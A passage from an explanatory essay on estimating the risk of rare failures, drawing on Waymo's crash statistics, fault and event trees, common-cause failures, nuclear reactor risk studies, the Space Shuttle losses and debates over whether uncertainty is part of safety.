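without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. For comparison, Google's self-driving fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015.

Fleets that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of passing. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, which makes the required distance much longer.

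| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A real 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

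The second row follows from the need for about a hundred failures (96 by Kalra and Paddock's formula). For an improvement of only 5%, they calculated a distance of 215 billion miles, which would take their hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. The distances in the injury column are much shorter, and most of the evidence since then has come from injuries.

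### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. According to its safety data, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

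Over those miles, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, and Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 and three. Three is a small count, so chance could have affected it substantially. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses, gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, that corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

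The reduction differs a good deal by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of human drivers' total but nearly half of Waymo's, probably because a careful car can still be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

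That study is also the best independent check on Waymo's figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This figure is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 (Carrier Management, 2026). IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, so it can cover every company that files federal reports, but it does not measure how often their cars crash.

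Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest models. So the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and the rule of three supports this. If none of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the human death rate. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 1.7, and with three it is 2.9.

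The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving (2026)* puts it at 1.34 for 2022. A fleet would need about 224 million clean miles to show that it matches that rate. These national rates include freeways and country roads, so they are only a rough guide to the streets where Waymo drives.

### How a record can mislead

A clean record in one city may only reflect how little driving was done there. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, zero crashes is compatible with an expected count as high as three, so the cars could be worse than human drivers there.

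Differences in reporting can distort the comparison more. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers leave about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported. IIHS's researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every report would have given about 290 crashes, compared with 200 expected of human drivers, and the cars would have appeared to crash 45% more often than humans instead of 68% less often. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

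Mismatched units can cause a similar error. Each police-reported crash in the U.S. involves about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with the nation's crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

A system also looks safer if its record comes from easier conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, which is fair, but it therefore doesn't measure the risk of riding on a freeway. It also includes no driving in snow.

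A result that changes with the location is a sign of trouble. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's data show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes rather than all police-reportable ones. It also compares Waymo's cars with human driving in the parts of the city that the cars use most. An insurer would be unwise to apply any of these figures to a new city without a wide margin.

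Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Empty cars must lower the injury rate somewhat, because fewer people are there to be injured. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain much of the improvement.

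Software updates are harder to deal with. Strigini (2025) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent versions account for most of the driving. But a bad update can make a system worse by any amount, and the miles driven before it are no evidence about the new fault. If the count restarted with each update, it would stay too small to establish a low death rate. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a version that it replaced after three months would have covered about 50 million. Even with no deaths, that gives an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

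Injuries accumulate much faster than deaths. In 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 34, which is enough to judge a single version. Injuries are an imperfect proxy for deaths, though, because the rates of minor and deadly accidents don't always rise and fall together, as Barnett's figures for American jets showed. For Waymo's rate of fatal crashes to match that of human drivers, its serious crashes would have to be about nineteen times as likely to kill, or more than six times as likely at the top of the interval. That seems unlikely for cars that keep to the speed limit on city streets. It is harder to rule out on freeways, where a rare software fault at high speed could kill people without first causing a run of minor injuries.

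## Estimating the risk of failures too rare to count

Even when a system has never failed, some of its parts usually have. By 1975, large commercial reactors in the U.S. had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, this showed only that the yearly chance of a meltdown was probably below 1.5% per reactor. But pumps, valves and switches fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them. An analyst can estimate how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would melt the fuel, and calculate how likely those combinations are. Engineers call this *probabilistic risk assessment*. The best-known early example is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT produced for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors.

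### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and traces the possible consequences. Suppose a chemical plant loses its normal cooling about once every ten years. It has two backup pumps, and either can cool the plant alone. If neither starts, the operators can try to connect a fire hose, but they are too slow one time in ten. The plant overheats only if normal cooling stops, both pumps fail and the operators are too slow. The analyst calculates the probability of that branch by multiplying the probabilities along it. But the probability of both pumps failing is missing, because nobody has a record of them failing together.

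A *fault tree* supplies it by working backward from a failure to its causes:

1. Put the unwanted event at the top, in this case "no backup cooling".
2. Ask what would directly cause it. Both pumps have to fail, so an AND gate connects it to "pump A fails" and "pump B fails".
3. Ask the same about each pump. A pump fails if its motor doesn't start (probability 0.004), if its valve sticks shut (0.003) or if someone left it switched off after maintenance (0.003). Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR gate.
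4. Stop at failures common enough to have a record, and calculate back up the tree. At an OR gate, add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. Each pump therefore fails on demand with probability 0.01. At an AND gate, multiply them, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The event tree then gives the yearly probability of overheating:

0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, calculated from figures that a maintenance department could collect in a few years.

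Real models are much larger. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, describe the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees and 21,730 basic events, including human errors. (One of the paper's four authors works at the plant.) The trees treat each part as either working or broken, which suits a switch better than a valve that leaks. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, made this point in reviewing the Reactor Safety Study for the commission. They still thought it wrong to call the method itself flawed, since it only applies logic. The errors come from the numbers analysts put in and the events they leave out.

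### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent protections, such as a flood in the room that holds both pumps, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Suppose 10% of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both. Then the common cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each pump fails on its own with probability 0.009. The probability that both fail is

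0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the earlier figure, or about one overheating in 90,000 years instead of one in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so adding a third pump would hardly reduce it.

| Number of pumps | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
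| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

Moving one of the two pumps to another building would reduce the risk more. If the move cut the common-cause share from 10% to 5%, the probability that both fail would drop to about 0.0006.

The common-cause share is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a single pump. In 1,000 tests of the pair, engineers should see about 20 pump failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of two. But if the 10% share is right, they should see only about one double failure, and a third of the time they would see none.

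Common causes also remove the warning that independent failures give. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. For every such accident, the first two failures should happen together about a hundred times without the third. As Lewis and colleagues noted, operators can learn a great deal from these partial failures. A common cause can produce all three failures the first time anything goes wrong.

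The tsunami of 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, supposed that each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The event that starts an accident can also damage the protections against it. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticizes reactor models for assuming that such events occur independently of the state of the protections. In the chemical plant example, multiplying 0.1 by 0.0001 leaves out the possibility that a storm could both cut power to the normal cooling and flood the backup pumps.

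A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 came close to melting a reactor in this way. The cables of redundant systems were not kept apart as the rules required, so the fire disabled several systems together. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The reactor's water then had to come from a single pump that was meant for another purpose and was too small to be enough in the long run. Workers repaired the valves in time to prevent a meltdown.

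The Reactor Safety Study had not identified fire as an important way for accidents to start. Its team later calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. They treated the failure time of the last four valves as random, and found a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues objected that the failure time was not random, because the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and stopped when it was empty. They wrote that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

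### Strength, load and the reliability index

Fault trees work for systems whose parts have records of failure. A bridge beam may have no such record, because beams of its kind rarely break. But engineers can measure how strong the beams are and how heavy the loads get, and a beam breaks when the load exceeds its strength.

Let R be the beam's strength and S the highest load it will meet in 50 years, in the same units. Suppose both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve) and neither depends on the other. The margin, R − S, then follows a normal distribution too. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. The *reliability index*, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

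β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is the share of the bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. The table compares a steel beam under steady loads with a timber beam under erratic ones.

| | Steel beam | Timber beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 100 | 100 |
| Mean highest load | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 8 | 16 |
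| Standard deviation of load | 6 | 12 |
| Safety factor | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Reliability index | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of failure | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 |

The *safety factor* here is the mean strength divided by the mean load. It is the same for both beams, yet the timber one is about 700 times as likely to fail. To reach an index of 4, the timber beam would need a mean strength of 140 and a safety factor of 2.33. So a safety factor does not determine a probability of failure, although engineers also use it as protection against things they don't know. (Investors use nearly the same formula to choose between portfolios.)

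The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, set a target index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The steel beam meets this target. The county's old bridge would not, because at the engineer's figure of 1 in 100,000 per year, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapsing within 50 years, an index of 3.3.

These probabilities depend heavily on the tails of the two bell curves, where engineers have the least data. If both standard deviations for the steel beam are 10% larger than estimated, the beam is more than four times as likely to fail. The shape of the curve matters even more. For extreme winds and floods, engineers often use a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. If the load on the beam follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as before, the probability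 of failure is about 1 in 2,100, fifteen times as high as with a bell curve. A few dozen measurements of the load would often be too few to show which curve was right. An annex to the main Eurocode also warns that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the calculation leaves out. The index is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how many structures will fail.

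### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The NRC estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors it expected by 1980, that meant an average of one meltdown every 200 years. The most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody, so the probability of a deadly accident was far lower. The NRC estimated a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill at least 1,000 people, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. It estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of 5.

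The F-N curves in the study's Executive Summary showed reactors as about 10,000 times less likely than other hazards to kill large numbers of people. But the comparison counted only early deaths. The summary's estimate for a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance was about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, and counting these would have produced a different curve.

After a year-long review, Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Its weak treatment of failures with a common cause made them too low, while its cautious assumptions and neglect of workers' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, made them too high. But the reviewers were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and partly because the team had invented incorrect statistical methods. In the television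 program *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer considered the estimate of the overall risk reliable. The new policy, which the commission's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), still supported wider use of the method. The staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

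The industry disputed parts of the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, which would make the true figure about 1 in 240,000. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supported Lewis on that point. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

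On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began when a routine disturbance shut the reactor down. A relief valve then stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked routine disturbances, small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect that ranking. The neglected ranking turned out to be more useful than the estimate of total risk that regulators had advertised. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook*, published in 1981, followed the reviewers' advice to use the method more widely.

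### Reactor predictions against experience

The world's reactors have since run long enough to roughly test a figure like 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the expected number of core-damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.75. Counts of the actual accidents differ. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Raju adds three smaller melts, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, which makes eight by the end of 2012. The last column of the table gives the Poisson probability of so many accidents at the predicted rate.

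| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reactors | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Only the five worst-damaged reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 6 |

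Raju argues that Fukushima must count as three accidents, because all three reactors contributed to the total of reactor-years. That is right for estimating the rate, but the last column assumes independent accidents, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are better treated there as one. Leaving out Chernobyl is also reasonable in a test of the Reactor Safety Study, which covered only American reactor types. With both changes, the record is weak evidence against the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the study's factor of 5 also applies to core melts, its upper limit is 1 in 4,000, which predicts about four accidents and fits most of the table.

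Still, every row has more accidents than predicted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a similar result for a rate of 1 in 10,000, the most cautious of the usual model-based figures. At that rate, about one accident would be expected, but three to five happened.

Manufacturers have published much lower figures for newer designs. Raju quotes 1 in 1.4 million per year for Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. Starting from a prior that treated all rates as equally likely, he found a probability of about 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million, even with Fukushima counted as one accident. He got similar results after allowing for large improvements over time. None of the reactors that melted was of these new designs, so the calculation is weak evidence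 about a design that really is much safer. But experience can't support the manufacturers' figures either, because by the rule of three, establishing a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

Some models give higher figures. *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems* (Garrick and Johnson, 2015) reports an estimate of one core-damage accident in 4,300 years for one American plant, with the high end of the range 8.5 times the low end. This estimate is close to the world's historical rate.

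But the historical rate may be out of date. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but notes that most happened in the industry's early years and many at experimental reactors. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the current rate from near misses, which are much more common than meltdowns. For each near miss, or *precursor*, a model gives the probability that it would have led to core damage. The estimated rate is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of reactor-years. For example, 20 near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 200 chance of ending in core damage, amount to 0.1 accidents, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

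By this method, the American rate was very high before Three Mile Island and fell about a hundredfold afterward. The paper quotes the NRC's estimate for 1969–1979 as 1 in 430, over forty times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. For recent years, Wheatley and colleagues found support for rates below 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at the best plants. This method gives better evidence than an untested model, because the near misses really happened. But it still depends on models for the probability that each near miss would have become an accident, and the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

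### The Space Shuttle

NASA did not use such models for the Shuttle's early flights. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an earlier calculation had given a probability of mission success so low that it discouraged the agency from making any more. Its engineers instead listed how each part could fail and what would follow, without estimating how likely each failure was.

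The Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

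The Shuttle flew 135 times before the program ended in 2011, and two orbiters were lost, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The loss rate was about 1 in 68 flights. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was about one in a million. A fairer test leaves out Challenger, since its crash prompted Feynman's question, and uses only the 110 flights that followed. At the managers' figure, the chance of losing at least one of those was about 1 in 900.

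The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree, so its inaccuracy is not evidence against fault trees. Counting past failures would have given a better estimate. A safety officer who reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights found 121 failures, or 1 in 24, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets.

Feynman also described a misuse of the safety factor. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the failure of one destroyed Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings, in one case a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Some at NASA called this a safety factor of three, but the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody could predict how deep the erosion would go next time.

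### Using a model whose total is doubtful

An engineer can often use a model to find the weakest part of a system without trusting the model's estimate of the total risk. The Reactor Safety Study found that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. The affected plants had already dealt with the problem by the time of the Lewis review.

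Designers can repeat this process. Garrick and Johnson describe a plant with two reactors whose designers ran a risk assessment, fixed the largest contributors to the risk and ran it again. In the first round, perfectly reliable service water would have reduced the frequency of core damage by 32%, and perfectly reliable electric power by 11%. By the fourth round, the figures were 4% for service water and 52% for electric power, and the estimated frequency of core melts had fallen to 6% of its original value. Electric power made up more of the total because the designers had removed so much of the other risk, not because it had become more dangerous.

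A model can also show how much a known fault matters. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, gives the example of inspectors who find that an emergency coolant pump has been broken for some time. In the chemical plant, a broken pump raises the probability that backup cooling fails from 0.0011 to 0.01. While the pump is broken, the plant is about nine times as likely to overheat, so the repair is urgent even if nobody trusts the figure of once in 90,000 years.

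These comparisons stay accurate despite many errors in the total, because the same error often affects both of the figures being compared. If the chemical plant loses its normal cooling twice as often as the analyst thought, the risk doubles, but the broken pump still makes it nine times worse. Wheatley and colleagues think reactor models are useful mainly for their relative figures.

An error in a risk estimate can reverse the ranking of options if it affects some more than others. An analyst who assumes that pumps fail independently would conclude that adding a third one cuts the probability of losing backup cooling by a factor of 100, and would recommend buying it. If 10% of pump failures come from a common cause that disables all the pumps, the third pump cuts that probability by only 7%, and moving a pump to another building would be a better use of the money.

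A model also can't rank a danger that the analysts left out. Garrick (2018), who had worked in the field for more than sixty years, named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*. He thought analysts knew how to make assessments more complete, including how to account for the way accidents at neighboring reactors affect each other and how crews could recover, but that plant owners often didn't ask for this because regulations didn't require it.

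## Allowing for error in the estimate

Once a pump has been started thousands of times, nobody seriously doubts how often it fails, but an engineer's estimate that a bridge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing each year could easily be ten times too low. Philosophers and risk analysts disagree about whether this uncertainty makes the bridge less safe or only means that people know less about how safe it is.

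### Is uncertainty part of safety?

Möller, who rejected the definition of safety as the inverse of risk, also concluded that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, and proposed relying on the best judgment people can share. In 2006 he extended the argument with Hansson and the philosopher Martin Peterson in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*, which made epistemic uncertainty a dimension of safety, alongside the size of the harm and its probability. On this view, a bridge becomes safer when inspectors confirm the engineer's estimate, even though neither the bridge nor the estimate has changed. A well-inspected bridge with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 might even be safer than an uninspected one at 1 in 100,000.

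As evidence, they pointed to engineers who add an extra safety barrier even after calculating that it will almost certainly never be needed. If safety were just a low probability of harm, such a barrier would add hardly any safety. But theorists have no agreed way to measure uncertainty in the estimate. Some replace a single probability with a range, such as 5% to 20%, and others grade each probability in the range by how reliable it is. Neither method determines how much added uncertainty is as bad as a doubled probability of harm.

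The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that safety is the opposite of risk, as long as "risk" includes the uncertainty. Aven (2010) defines the risk of an activity as the "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences". A probability is then only a tool for expressing the uncertainty, and it can hide how little evidence it is based on. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gives an offshore oil diver a 1% chance of health problems from diving over the next thirty years, because there is no strong evidence of any at the time. The 1% might have been a fair reading of the little evidence there was, but many real divers became seriously ill.

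Aven's main case is a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, with neighbors less than a kilometer away. The first risk assessment was done before the engineering studies. When the contractor redid it using the design details, the estimated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people rose by a factor of 56. The analysts had also assumed that if a passing ship hit a tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once, presumably from sparks. In Aven's simplified model of the plant, immediate ignition kills no neighbors, but later ignition kills five or ten. With a 30% chance of immediate ignition, the model gives 0.0056 expected deaths. Raising that chance to 100% lowers the figure to zero, so this assumption alone can make the neighbors appear to face no risk.

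In a 2008 article on safety and morality, J. A. E. Macpherson explains the extra barriers differently. Macpherson defines safety in terms of the probability of losing something of value, without treating uncertainty separately. In this account, engineers add barriers where safety is very important because they know that they may have made a mistake in the calculations or the construction, and that an improbable failure can happen even if they have not.

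But a possible mistake in the calculations is itself epistemic uncertainty. Macpherson would count it in the probability, Aven in the risk, and Möller, Hansson and Peterson in the safety, and all of them would understand why the engineer builds the barrier. Much of this dispute is about words, and it continues. The Society for Risk Analysis defined safety as the antonym of risk in 2018. Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025), in *What is safety?*, asked 518 people in North America that question, about half of them safety professionals, and found no agreed definition. The substantive disagreement is over whether a single probability can express all the doubt that matters to a decision.

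### Two designs with the same average risk

Suppose a company can build either of two designs of plant. Design A has a yearly accident probability of 1 in 10,000, which the company knows from long experience. Design B is new, and may have a flaw. There is a 90% chance that its yearly accident probability is only 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that the flaw is real and the probability is 9.1 in 10,000. On average, that makes

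0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.00091 = 0.0001

which is the same as for A. For one plant in one year, the two designs are equally likely to have an accident. The company, however, plans to run 100 plants for 40 years, or 4,000 plant-years.

| Over 4,000 plant-years | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no accidents | 67% | 87% |
| Chance of one or two | 32% | 6% |
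| Chance of three or more | 0.8% | 7% |

Design B is more likely to go the forty years without an accident, but it is also about nine times as likely to have at least three accidents. The flaw is either in all 100 plants or in none, so the doubt about B works much like a common-cause failure.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for what someone would count after repeating an activity a great many times, and "probability" for a degree of belief about that frequency. An analyst who is unsure of the frequency draws a family of risk curves, each with its own level of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick added the family because whenever they presented a single risk curve, somebody asked how confident they were in it. The analyst is 90% confident that the true frequencies do not exceed the 90% curve. All the curves coincide for design A, but for design B the 90% curve is at 1 in 100,000 and the 95%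 curve is ninety-one times as high.

A Bayesian would answer that probability is enough to handle all of this. The 90% and the 10% are probabilities, and the table follows from them. Someone who thinks three accidents are exactly three times as bad as one should be indifferent between the designs, while someone who thinks a third accident would end the industry should prefer A. So "1 in 10,000" leaves out only the rest of the probability distribution.

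The 10% is a guess. If the chance of a flaw is 30%, B's average risk is 2.8 in 10,000, nearly three times A's. A Bayesian can also average over several guesses, but at some point the committee is just choosing numbers. Hansson observed that people could not cope with treating every decision as uncertain, so they reduce their doubts to a probability, or even to a plain belief. This makes the decision manageable, but it also makes it easy to forget that the 10% was a guess.

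The doubt about B has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that the company can reduce it. Suppose an inspection would reveal for certain whether the flaw is real. The company builds B if there is no flaw and A if there is, and can then expect

0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.076 accidents

instead of 0.4. No inspection can do this for A, whose risk is already known. Even without an inspection, the company could start with B and change to A after the first accident. If the change were instant and free, this would bring the expected number down to about 0.17.

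The company would also learn quickly. An accident in the first plant-year would raise the probability of the flaw from 10% to 91%. A thousand plant-years without an accident would cut B's estimated risk to about 1 in 20,000, half of A's. The company therefore has a good reason to choose B, the design it knows less about, if it can test or back out. That reason disappears if it must commit to all 100 plants on the first day, and it then has to choose between B's better chance of no accidents and A's smaller chance of repeated ones.

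### The chance that the argument is wrong

With design B, the engineers at least knew which flaw to look for. More often the worry is that the analysis contains a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, it does so on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs also covers the case in which the argument is flawed:

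P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

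A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to be careful, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong. A flaw can also be in the model or the theory rather than the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Checking the arithmetic would not have corrected Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

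The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very low. If the engineer's analysis of the county's bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing if it is, the correction raises the engineer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 by only a tenth. If both chances are 1 in 100, which is more plausible for an old bridge with a sealed casing, the risk is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the engineer's estimate.

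Ord and colleagues' main example is the particle collider. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might produce a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

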